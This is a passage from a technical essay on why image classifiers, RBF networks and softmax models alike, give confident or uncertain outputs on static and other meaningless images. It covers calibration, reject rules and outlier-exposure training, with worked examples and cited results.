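| The same with offsets of 2 and 0 | 0.13 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.12 |
| Softmax over negative squared distances | 0.02 / 0.98 | almost 0 / almost 1 |
| The same with a rubbish constant | 0.02 / 0.98 | almost 0 / almost 0 (rubbish almost 1) |

All five designs classify x = 1 correctly. Ordinary test images are also fairly close to the training data, so a good test score doesn't show which of these behaviours a network has on static.

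### The squared distance that cancels

The softmax over negative squared distances fails for a simple algebraic reason. For a centre c_k, the logit expands to

−‖x − c_k‖² = −‖x‖² + 2c_k·x − ‖c_k‖²

The term −‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax. The rest of each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights 2c_k and offset −‖c_k‖². In the example, the logits reduce to −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, which differ by 4x, or 40 at x = 10. The classifier is therefore linear, and its confidence grows with distance as it does for any other linear classifier.

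*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) derives this for a network that compares a picture's features with one stored point per class. Squared distance still worked well there, and the paper suggests this is because the earlier layers can learn all the non-linearity the task requires. That is a reason to expect good accuracy, but it has no bearing on how the network classifies inputs far from the stored points.

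Dividing each Gaussian output by the sum of the outputs has the same effect, since exp(−81) / (exp(−81) + exp(−121)) is exactly the softmax over negative squared distances. Normalising the outputs to look like ordinary probabilities therefore discards the information that both were tiny.

The cancellation requires every class to have the same width. If γ is 0.5 for the negative centre and 1 for the positive one, the logits at x = 10 are −60.5 and −81, and the network chooses the negative class with near-certainty although its centre is farther away. Far enough out, the class with the widest unit has the highest logit in every direction, and its margin grows with the square of the distance.

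Without the rubbish constant, the cancellation is exact in LeNet-5's output layer. Each code consists of 84 values of +1 or −1, so every code has a squared length of 84 and the offsets cancel too. This leaves a linear classifier on the 84 features. Its logits are bounded because LeCun and colleagues used a scaled hyperbolic tangent that keeps each feature between −1.7159 and 1.7159. But the gap between logits can be large even when the features are small. Suppose the code for a 3 differs from every other digit's code in 20 places, and some static produces features equal to one tenth of the code for a 3. The penalty is then about 68 for the 3 and 76 for each of the other digits. All ten penalties are very high, yet a softmax without the constant gives the 3 a probability of 0.997. With a constant of exp(−10), almost all the probability goes to rubbish.

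The constant works because it contains no −‖x‖² term, so the squared length of the input no longer cancels. In the one-dimensional example, the rubbish score exceeds both class scores once the squared distance to the nearer centre exceeds 5. This happens when x is above 3.24 or below −3.24, so the accepted region is closed. At x = 0, halfway between the centres, the two classes get almost 0.5 each and rubbish gets less than 0.01. The constant thus separates an input that could belong to either class from one that belongs to neither, whereas the readout without offsets gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

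Someone still has to choose the level of hidden activity below which an RBF network treats an input as spurious. Vasconcelos, who suggested an extra output for when the hidden units are inactive, would raise this level gradually and stop just before the network begins to reject a substantial number of real digits.

### Offsets in practice

The offsets of 2 and 0 may look contrived, but nothing in ordinary training keeps offsets equal. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove a closely related result for support vector machines, which are two-class classifiers. With the common Gaussian kernel, such a machine computes a weighted sum of Gaussian units centred on training points, adds an offset b, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Far from every training point the sum tends to 0, so the sign of b decides.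 The region of positive answers is therefore bounded if b is negative and unbounded if b is positive. (If b is exactly 0, the answer depends on the sign of the sum as it dies away.)

To recognise several classes, you can train one machine for each class against all the others and call an input unknown if every machine classifies it as negative. But if one machine has a positive offset b, all the empty space is assigned to that machine's class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that b can be positive or negative in ordinary use because it depends on the training data. Their version changes the training problem so that a strong enough penalty keeps every offset negative.

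One of Vasconcelos's trained networks suggests how this fault can arise. The network used his compromise design, which applies a Gaussian to a weighted sum, and was trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. It assigned points to one class even when they were far from that class's cluster, because the hidden units had become detectors for the other class. It had in effect learned "class 1 unless there is evidence of class 2", which works on the training points. Vasconcelos thought this unlikely with more classes and didn't observe it in his digit experiments.

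### How far is far enough for an RBF network

Hein and colleagues found no published proof that RBF networks become unsure far from their data, although people already knew it informally, so they proved a bound. It applies to a softmax over K logits of the form

f_k(x) = a_k1 exp(−γ‖x − x_1‖²) + … + a_kN exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

where x_1 to x_N are the centres and there are no offsets. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest centre. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their readout weights over all the centres, and let A be the largest of these totals. Then every class has a probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε whenever

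r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

The proof is short. No Gaussian unit's output exceeds exp(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than A exp(−γr²). The condition on r is a rearrangement of the requirement that this number be at most log(1 + Kε). The softmax probability of class k is

1 / (exp(f_1 − f_k) + … + exp(f_K − f_k))

and each of the K terms in the sum now lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/K divided by 1 + Kε, which is no less than 1/K − ε.

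In the two-centre example, A is 8. With ε = 0.01, the condition becomes r² ≥ 6.0, so both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least 2.45 from the nearest centre.

The theorem is stated for a network trained with cross-entropy loss and centred on its training points, but the proof uses neither fact. It does assume that the logits have no offsets. With offsets, the differences between logits tend to the differences between offsets instead of to zero, so the output tends to the softmax of the offsets, which is uniform only if the offsets are equal.

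For a digit classifier, the width of the units matters far more than the readout weights. If A is 10,000 and ε is again 0.01, γr² has to be at least 11.6, and making A a hundred times larger only raises this to 16.2. With γ = 0.06, the bound covers every picture at least 13.9 from the nearest centre. That should include uniform static, which is about 15.7 from a typical MNIST digit. With γ = 0.01, the required distance is 34, but two valid pictures can be at most 28 apart, so the bound covers no valid picture. The confidence on static might still be low, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

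Rescaling every input to the same length also limits how far away anything can be. In *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992) start from the fact that, for inputs of length 1,

‖x − t‖² = 1 + ‖t‖² − 2x·t

so the distance to a centre t depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs. A radial unit is then an ordinary unit with an unusual activation function. A sigmoid unit can closely imitate a Gaussian one if its offset is below minus the length of its weight vector. Under that condition the sigmoid stays on its lower tail, where it is nearly exponential. In their experiments, ordinary networks trained by backpropagation did not always meet this condition.

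If the centres also have length 1, no input can be more than 2 from a centre. For pictures without negative pixels the limit is √2, so r² can't exceed 2. The digit reader with A = 10,000 would then need a γ of at least 5.8 for the bound to cover any pictures at all. Narrow units can still distinguish inputs after rescaling, but the network can no longer recognise noise by its unusual length.

### The adversarial test of 2014

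Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their RBF network on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount, here 0.25, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The RBF network got 55.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered test digits. A maxout network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning that the networks have low confidence when they are wrong.

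The 1.2 per cent figure fits the formula Goodfellow and colleagues give for an RBF output, in which a class's probability is a Gaussian function of the distance to that class's centre. The figure can't have come from a ten-way softmax, whose largest probability is never below 10 per cent. The Gaussian outputs are separate, so their confidences are not on the same scale as the maxout network's.

Normalising the outputs could have raised the network's confidence considerably. If the highest of ten outputs is 0.012 and the others are 0.001 each, dividing by the sum turns 0.012 into 0.57. If the others are 0.0001 each, it becomes 0.93. The average of 1.2 per cent is therefore evidence for a design with separate outputs, and a network with the same centres and a softmax over distances might have been confidently wrong. The absence of errors on Gaussian noise presumably also depends on the separate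 outputs, so the fairest comparison in that test is the maxout network with separate sigmoids, which failed on 68 per cent of the noise.

The fall from 60.6 to 1.2 per cent is still a real difference within one network, and could be used to set a threshold. But much of it may reflect the size of the change to the picture. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the picture a distance of 7, and a typical digit is only about 9.4 from a blank picture. A random change of that size would usually also move the digit away from its centre and lower the output. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report the RBF network's confidence after random changes.

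The RBF network also made fewer errors than softmax regression on digits altered to fool a maxout network. On the altered digits that the maxout network got wrong, the RBF network chose the same wrong digit 16.0 per cent of the time. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same digit 54.3 per cent of the time, so the RBF network must have been wrong on about 16.0/54.3, or 29 per cent, of these digits. The same calculation gives about 65 per cent for softmax regression. For this attack, at least, some of the RBF network's advantage came from more accurate labels and not only from lower confidence.

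### What the caution costs

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the choice between linear and radial units as a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of its targets that it detects. A linear unit responds broadly, so it has high recall but gives many false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. A radial unit gives few false alarms but misses genuine examples that differ slightly from the pattern it is centered on.

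Suppose a Gaussian unit is centred on an image of a 1, drawn as a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels high, with those 40 pixels at 1 and all the others at 0. A blank image differs from it in 40 pixels, so the squared distance is 40. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel removes 20 bright pixels and adds 20 new ones, so the squared distance is again 40. Moving it by two pixels makes the squared distance 80. Whatever the value of γ, the unit therefore gives a blank image the same output as a 1 moved by one pixel, and a higher output than a 1 moved by two.

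A linear unit whose weights form the same stroke gives 40 for the original 1, 20 for the 1 moved by a pixel and 0 for the blank picture. This order is more sensible, but the unit also gives about 20 for uniform static, because the 40 pixels under the stroke average one half. The Gaussian unit does not have this problem, because the squared distance between static and the stroke is about 261.

More stored points can cover the shifted strokes, but every combination of shift, slant and thickness may then need its own unit. Vasconcelos notes that the number of radial units needed for the same quality of approximation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Such variation also raises the error of ordinary networks. When LeCun and colleagues straightened the slanted digits in MNIST, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 5.0 to 2.4 per cent, and that of an ordinary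 network with 300 hidden units fell from 4.7 to 1.6 per cent.

A shallow RBF network can represent only a limited range of functions, but this low capacity doesn't explain its low confidence on noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, a model with low capacity can make many different confident predictions. Softmax regression also has low capacity, and it is confident over most of the input space.

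Stacking radial units in several layers might give both caution and flexibility. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model in which the quadratic terms were strong enough to resist adversarial changes had a high error even on its training set. One likely difficulty is that the Gaussian is almost flat far from its centre. At x = 10, the output of the unit centred at +1 has a slope of about 10^−34, so gradient descent would barely move the centre. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) trains a variant of RBF units using a substitute for the true derivative of the exponential, and defends this by comparing it to other training methods that also adjust the gradient.

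### Attacks aimed at radial classifiers

The flat slope also complicates security tests. An attack that follows the gradient of a Gaussian output can stall far from the centres, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The logarithm of the same output is not flat there (its slope at x = 10 is −18), so a fair test has to account for attacks that avoid the flat region.

Networks with radial units have so far resisted direct attacks better than ordinary networks, at least in the results of people who were proposing the radial design. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that attacks towards a chosen wrong class succeeded less often on deep RBF networks than on an ordinary convolutional network, and that the few that succeeded got very low confidence. Adding noise during training made every type of attack in the comparison less successful.

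*Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines pictures altered to fool neural networks. When an attack could make large changes, the pictures that fooled a convolutional network with RBF layers showed clear features of another class. Those that fooled a standard network only looked like noisy versions of the originals. If this holds generally, a person might agree with some of the radial network's mistakes.

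These attacks start from real photographs or digits, but a search can also start from static, as the search for fooling images does. If each output is a separate Gaussian on raw pixels, we can calculate what such a search would have to find. With γ = 0.06, an output of 0.9 requires a picture within 1.3 of the stored centre, whereas a typical digit is 9.4 from a blank picture. A picture that close would look much like the stored digit, so it wouldn't be meaningless. A softmax over squared distances doesn't give this protection, because a picture can be far from every centre and still get a confidence near 1. The argument also doesn't apply to units that measure distances between features, because metamers show that noise can have almost the same features as a photograph.

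## What a classifier should output on a meaningless image

The experiments on static count low confidence as success and high confidence as failure. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier, and Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, want the output there to be close to uniform. Calibration means that a classifier's probabilities match how often its labels are right. This definition doesn't rule out giving 93 per cent to a label for static, although it may seem to. The better arguments for a uniform output rest on assumptions that one can reasonably reject.

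### Calibration on digits and on a mixed stream

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the label the network chooses, P̂ is its confidence and Y is the correct label. The probability on the left refers to a joint distribution of pictures and labels. If that distribution contains only digits, the network's output on static has no effect on the equation. One could alter the network so that it labelled every square of static as a 5 with 100 per cent confidence, and its calibration would be exactly as good as before.

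Methods that improve calibration have the same limit. Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used to correct a network's confidence come from the same distribution as the test pictures. In 1990, Denker and LeCun used a separate "calibration" set of digits to turn raw outputs into probabilities. Their formula divides the density of one digit's outputs by the density of all the digits' outputs, so it cancels any sign that an output is unlike any digit's.

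Calibration depends on how a classifier handles noise only if the test images include noise. Suppose 90 per cent of the images are digits, on which the classifier has 99 per cent confidence and 99 per cent accuracy. The other 10 per cent are noise, for which every digit label is wrong. The first row of the table uses the 92.8 per cent average confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on a maxout network's errors.

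| Output on noise | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit, with 92.8% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |
| Uniform over ten digits | 90.1% | 89.1% | 1 point |
| Rubbish class, with 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0 |

The uniform output is much better than the confident one, but it still isn't calibrated. Labels given 10 per cent confidence should be right a tenth of the time, and on meaningless images they are never right. The classifier can choose a correct label only if it has a rubbish class.

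A ten-way softmax can also close the gap without being useful, by giving every picture, digit or noise, a confidence of 89.1 per cent. Exactly 89.1 per cent of its labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on this stream, but it still labels static as a digit with that confidence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, point out a more extreme case, in which a predictor ignores its input, uses only the overall frequencies of the labels and is still perfectly calibrated.

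So a classifier can be calibrated without giving a uniform output on noise, even when the test includes noise. A uniform output would be calibrated if each noise picture had a randomly drawn digit as its "correct" label, because it would then be right 10 per cent of the time and the one-point gap would disappear.

### Uniform as an assumption about noise

Meinke and Hein do treat noise as if it had random labels. They start from an identity that holds for any stream made up of two sources, "in" and "out":

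p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) p(in|x) + p(y|x, out) p(out|x)

An ordinary softmax estimates p(y|x, in), the class distribution for an image that came from the training source. For an image that came from elsewhere, Meinke and Hein assign a probability of 1/K to each of the K classes. For example, a digit classifier might give an image of static a 0.98 probability of being a 3 when there is only a 1 per cent chance that it came from the digit source. The combined probability of a 3 is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. This lowers the confidence without changing the ranking of the digits.

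The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(in|x) = p(x|in) p(in) / (p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out))

Meinke and Hein model both densities, p(x|in) and p(x|out), as sums of Gaussians. If every Gaussian in the "out" model is wider than every Gaussian in the "in" model, p(out|x) tends to 1 far from the data, and the output approaches a uniform distribution even when the classifier inside is a ReLU network. The same effect, which is useful here, gives the widest unit the highest probability far from the data in a softmax over distances.

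The identity holds for any label distribution on unrelated pictures, so it doesn't imply the value 1/K. Meinke and Hein concede that a label distribution for such pictures "might seem strange", and they choose the uniform one, which gives each class 1/K, because the pictures have no relation to the task.

Liu and colleagues try to derive the uniform part. They replace calibration error with a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss (such as cross-entropy) whose expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The true probabilities are unknown outside the training domain, so they look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss.

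With ten digits, a uniform prediction has a log loss of ln 10, or 2.30, whichever digit is correct. A prediction of 92.8 per cent for a 5 and 0.8 per cent for each other digit has a loss of 0.07 if the label is 5, but 4.83 if it is anything else. Any prediction that isn't uniform gives some class less than 10 per cent, and if that class is correct, the loss exceeds 2.30. Only the uniform prediction therefore minimises the worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of scoring rules, and arrive at the same mixture as Meinke and Hein.

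But their worst case covers only the ten digits, and static isn't any of them. Log loss is undefined when no label is correct. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and a target, still works if the target is set to 0 for every digit. The confident prediction then scores 0.86, and the uniform one scores 10 × 0.1², or 0.10, which is the lowest score possible for ten probabilities that add up to 1. Ten separate outputs of zero would score 0, so by this measure uniform is only the best that a softmax without a rubbish class can do.

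The worst case is also pessimistic for unfamiliar images that do have a correct label, such as digits in an unusual typeface. For these images, the confident prediction has a lower average log loss than the uniform one if the favoured class is right more than about 53 per cent of the time.

### A patient behind the blank scan

Some meaningless images still have a true label. Suppose a scanner fails and sends a picture of static to a medical classifier. The patient is still either ill or healthy, but the static contains no information about which. If 95 per cent of patients are healthy, the correct probabilities given this picture are 95 per cent healthy and 5 per cent ill, the same as before the scan.

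Uniform probabilities would be wrong here because their log loss is always 0.69, while the class frequencies have an average loss of 0.20. The class frequencies are also calibrated, so a well-calibrated classifier should be 95 per cent confident on noise in this case. Some networks do move towards the class frequencies on unfamiliar images. However, the class frequencies have a loss of 3.00 when the patient turns out to be ill, and someone who doesn't trust them to hold for failed scans may prefer uniform probabilities for their lower worst-case loss.

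The choice between outputting equal probabilities and outputting class frequencies hardly matters for MNIST, because the digits are about equally common. It matters a great deal when some classes are much more common than others. If 95 per cent of patients are healthy, a classifier that outputs class frequencies will report "95 per cent healthy" for a meaningless image, and a doctor can't distinguish this from the same output for a clear scan.

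### Two meanings of 50 per cent

A uniform output has a similar problem. If a classifier only has to distinguish 4s from 9s, it should output 0.5 and 0.5 for a digit that is equally likely to be either. A rule that requires uniform outputs on noise gives static the same two numbers, so no threshold or formula applied to them can distinguish the ambiguous digit from static. The table shows the ideal outputs under several rules for a classifier trained on 70 per cent 4s and 30 per cent 9s.

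| Rule for static | Digit halfway between 4 and 9 | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Class frequencies | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Rubbish class | 0.5 / 0.5, rubbish 0 | 0 / 0, rubbish 1 |
| Separate outputs near zero | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Separate novelty score | 0.5 / 0.5, novelty 0 | anything, novelty 1 |

Intermediate values are no clearer. An output of 0.7 and 0.3 could come from a slightly ambiguous 4, or from a picture that would be a perfect 4 if it were a digit but has only a 40 per cent chance of being one, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In general, K probabilities that add up to 1 contain only K − 1 free numbers, but the mixture depends on K − 1 class probabilities and also on p(in|x). A rubbish output or a novelty score supplies the missing number.

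With ten classes the confusion is less serious in practice. A smudged digit might be a 4 or a 9, but hardly ever all ten digits with equal probability, so a flat output is a good sign of noise. This reply works only if one looks at the whole output. The confidence alone still mixes the two kinds of doubt, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show. They prove that a classifier trained to be uniform on outside pictures has, at its optimum, a confidence of

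p(in|x) × (highest class probability if in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K

Suppose a smudged digit has a 95 per cent chance of being a digit and is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. The classifier's confidence is 0.48. A letter that resembles a 3 might have a 50 per cent chance of being a digit and, if it is one, a 98 per cent chance of being a 3. The confidence for the letter is 0.54, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the digit. A classifier with a rubbish class would assign that class a probability of 0.5 for the letter and 0.05 for the digit. But a user who looked only at the highest digit output would still see a higher score for the letter, 0.49 against 0.475.

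Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that networks trained with a uniform target, with a rubbish class or with a separate in-or-out output detected outside pictures about equally well when the rest of the training was the same. The loss of information is certain in principle, but it seems to have made little difference in their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Refusing to answer

Another reply is that both pictures call for the same action. A machine that can pass difficult cases to a person may not need to determine why a case is difficult. The standard account of when to refer a case goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version based on costs, in which a classifier should refuse whenever the expected cost of an answer exceeds the cost of refusing. If a wrong label costs ten times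 as much as a refusal, the classifier should refuse whenever its highest class probability is below 0.9.

Under this rule, a classifier that gives a uniform output on static refuses to answer, as it should. With a confidence of 92.8 per cent it answers, because the estimated risk is only 7.2 per cent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. That could help with a network that labels most noise as a 5, though a stricter threshold for 5s would also reject genuine 5s.

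But an ambiguous digit and a meaningless image sometimes require different actions. In the cheque reader of LeCun and colleagues, a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has still been cut out correctly, whereas half of an 8 means that the cut was wrong. If a classifier gives both low confidence, the system lacks the information it needs to choose a cut, which is presumably one reason the system had a rubbish term.

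Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a machine that may meet both kinds of picture. It should refuse when

a × (1 − highest class probability) + b × p(x|out) / p(x|in) > c

where a, b and c depend on the costs and on how common outside pictures are. With b = 0 this is Chow's rule. The second term compares how likely the picture is under the two sources, and involves no class probabilities at all.

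With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.1, a digit split evenly between two classes has a first term of 0.4, and the machine refuses it. Static classified with 92.8 per cent confidence has a first term of only 0.058, but the machine still refuses it if it is more than about 0.42 times as likely under the outside source as under the digit source. If the picture could never have come from the digit source, the machine always refuses it, whatever the class probabilities. A confident softmax on static is then harmless as long as something else computes the second term. That term is hard to compute because p(x|out) is usually unknown, as Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge.

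They also give a reason why a perfectly trained classifier may be confident about an unfamiliar image. Suppose the true probabilities for a picture are 0.0099 for a 4, 0.0001 for a 9 and 0.99 for some unknown class. A classifier whose only classes are 4 and 9 must divide their probabilities by the total, 0.01, which gives 0.99 for a 4 and 0.01 for a 9. These are the correct probabilities if the picture is known to be a 4 or a 9. If the true probabilities are instead 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, the same division gives 0.5 for each digit. In both cases, the softmax output does not show that the unknown class has a probability of 0.99.

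### What a separate score would measure

The logits may still contain a trace of novelty that the softmax discards. For K logits z_1 to z_K, Liu and colleagues use the score

K / (K + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Two logits of 5 and two logits of −5 both give a softmax of 0.5 and 0.5, but the scores are 0.007 and 0.993 respectively. This separates the ambiguous digit from the static if the logits drop when the image is static, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Separate sigmoids and rubbish outputs also depend on training, so they make a correct output possible but don't guarantee it, as the failure of the maxout network with separate sigmoids showed.

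Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores do not measure novelty. Scores based on class probabilities measure doubt about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network has good reason to be unsure about them even though they come from the same source as its training data. These scores separated such photographs from pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6, so the ambiguity problem also arises outside toy examples with two classes. The networks made the opposite error on pictures of stripes. They were as confident as on ImageNet's own photographs, and every score based on class probabilities did about as well as chance.

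Other scores measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could identify dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the training did not require the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs.

They consider a rubbish class, an extra class for anything else, the most natural fix, but how well it works depends on its training examples. One network learned to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the rubbish class. It then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

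These tests use photographs, and static can be an easier case. If the training data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outside data are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, the points −2 and 2 have the same training density. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the outside source as under the training source, and −2 is only 0.0025 times as likely, so the training density is a poor guide to which point came from outside. If the outside source is uniform noise, however, its density is the same for every picture, and the ratio of the two densities depends only on the training density. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking pictures by the true training density is equivalent to using the best possible detector of uniform noise. They count this against density models, since detecting noise well is little evidence of detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects. For uniform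 static, the density is the right score if it can be estimated well.

Li and colleagues also object to scores based on uncertainty about a network's weights. This uncertainty disappears as the training set grows, because more data determine the weights more precisely, but unfamiliar pictures remain just as unfamiliar. The objection is weaker for some radial models. Liu and colleagues describe a Gaussian process, a Bayesian relative of the RBF network, whose variance at a picture depends on Gaussian functions of its distances to the training pictures. If a picture of static is far from all the training pictures, the variance is close to its maximum of 1, and adding more digits to the training set wouldn't change that unless they were close to the static.

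Some researchers call a model "distance aware" if its uncertainty rises with the distance from the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adopts this definition and proves that its own method meets it under certain conditions. The definition uses the average squared distance to all the training pictures. If the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, that average equals the squared distance to the mean training picture plus a constant. On MNIST, a distance-aware model would then be least uncertain about the mean of all the digits, a grey blur that nobody would read as a digit.

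## Training ordinary networks to be unsure on noise, 2014 to 2026

Ordinary training sets contain no noise images, so an obvious fix is to add some. Vasconcelos tried this in the 1990s by training digit classifiers on random patterns, but they became only modestly better at rejecting letters. The approach has often worked better since 2014, though the results depend heavily on which images are in the training set.

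### Retraining on the failures

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on Gaussian noise until it gave none of the noise images a confidence above 0.5. A network of the same kind without that training had exceeded 0.5 on 98.35 per cent of them. Accuracy on real digits did not change. But altering a noise image by a single small step along the gradient could still produce a confident error. The training had lowered confidence on the noise images but left the network sensitive to well-chosen changes. Random noise seldom contains such a change, so training on more of it would remove the problem slowly.

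Nguyen and colleagues gave their networks an extra output for fooling images. They evolved images to fool one network, added them to the training set under the new label, trained a new network, and then evolved images to fool the new network. All the images used the pattern encoding. Half came from the first generation of a search and half from the last.

Retraining on fooling images failed on MNIST. The researchers first added 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there were of each digit, but evolution still produced images that the retrained network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. Repeating the process for 15 rounds, with 1,000 more images each time, didn't help, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training set by the end.

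On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the network's median confidence in the evolved pictures from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. Without that imbalance, retraining didn't prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. A test with pictures from PicBreeder, which people had bred to be recognisable, supports this. The retrained ImageNet network assigned 45 of 70 such pictures to the fooling class, although its training had included none like them. It had apparently learned the general look of the encoding's pictures. The 11.7 per cent therefore measures resistance to one family of pictures, and the network may be no better on static. Some of the 45 pictures presumably did show something that the network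 classified correctly before retraining, so retraining probably introduced some errors too.

### One penalty, several kinds of outlier

Later methods mostly dropped the extra class and trained the existing outputs to be uniform on outliers, the pictures added to the training set as examples of what doesn't belong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

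average over training pictures of −log p(correct label)

+ λ × average over outliers of −(1/K)(log p_1 + … + log p_K)

The first line is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output, weighted by λ (0.5 in the image experiments). With ten classes, this cross-entropy has a minimum of 2.30, reached when the output on an outlier is uniform. It is 4.35 when the network gives 92.8 per cent to a 5 and 0.8 per cent to each other digit.

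The derivative of the outlier term with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K. For the confident output, it is 0.828 for the digit 5 and −0.092 for every other digit, so gradient descent lowers the highest logit and raises the others until they are all equal, rather than lowering them all together.

Two earlier papers use the same outlier term. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant ln K. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call it the Entropic Open-Set loss. Differences between the results therefore come largely from the outliers, networks and tests used.

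The choice of outliers matters even in two dimensions. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points, with 100 outliers scattered over a square of side 100. The network was still overconfident around the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from a square of side 40 instead, the network was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else in the large square. Filling the large square as densely as the small one would take 6.25 times as many points. In 784 dimensions, with the same ratio of sides, it would take about 10^312 times as many. Nobody can cover the space of pictures by sampling, so any success has to come from the network generalising from the outliers it gets.

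Sometimes this training doesn't generalise at all. Lee and colleagues trained one network on house numbers (SVHN), with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and another on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as outliers. For each network, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of test pictures from the dataset it was trained to classify. The table gives the percentage of outside pictures below that threshold, first for ordinary training and then with the penalty. The noise is Gaussian, clipped to the valid pixel range, and LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

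| Training data | Outliers in training | Test pictures | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 56.1 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN scenes | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Gaussian noise | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The second network learned to be unsure about little besides house numbers. Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers didn't represent the other kinds of outside picture well enough, while CIFAR-10's varied photographs evidently did.

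To address this, Lee and colleagues generate outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, makes pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. They also reward the generator for pictures that leave the classifier unsure, which should place its output around the edge of the training data. With these outliers, the share of LSUN scenes rejected by the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 14.0 to 39.1 per cent.

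That gain partly depended on tuning, since the researchers chose settings separately for each test collection. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code on another network, using the same settings for every collection, and found that GAN outliers raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1 to 89.6 per cent. Fine-tuning the same network with real photographs as outliers raised the average to 97.2 per cent.

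### Photographs as outliers, noise as the test

For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR. They fine-tuned a trained network for ten passes through the data. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of reduced-size images from 200 ImageNet classes, they used photographs from a larger version of ImageNet as outliers.

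The next table uses a stricter threshold, which catches 95 per cent of the outside pictures. It gives the percentage of real test pictures wrongly flagged as outside pictures at that threshold, so lower is better.

| Training data | Outside pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 |
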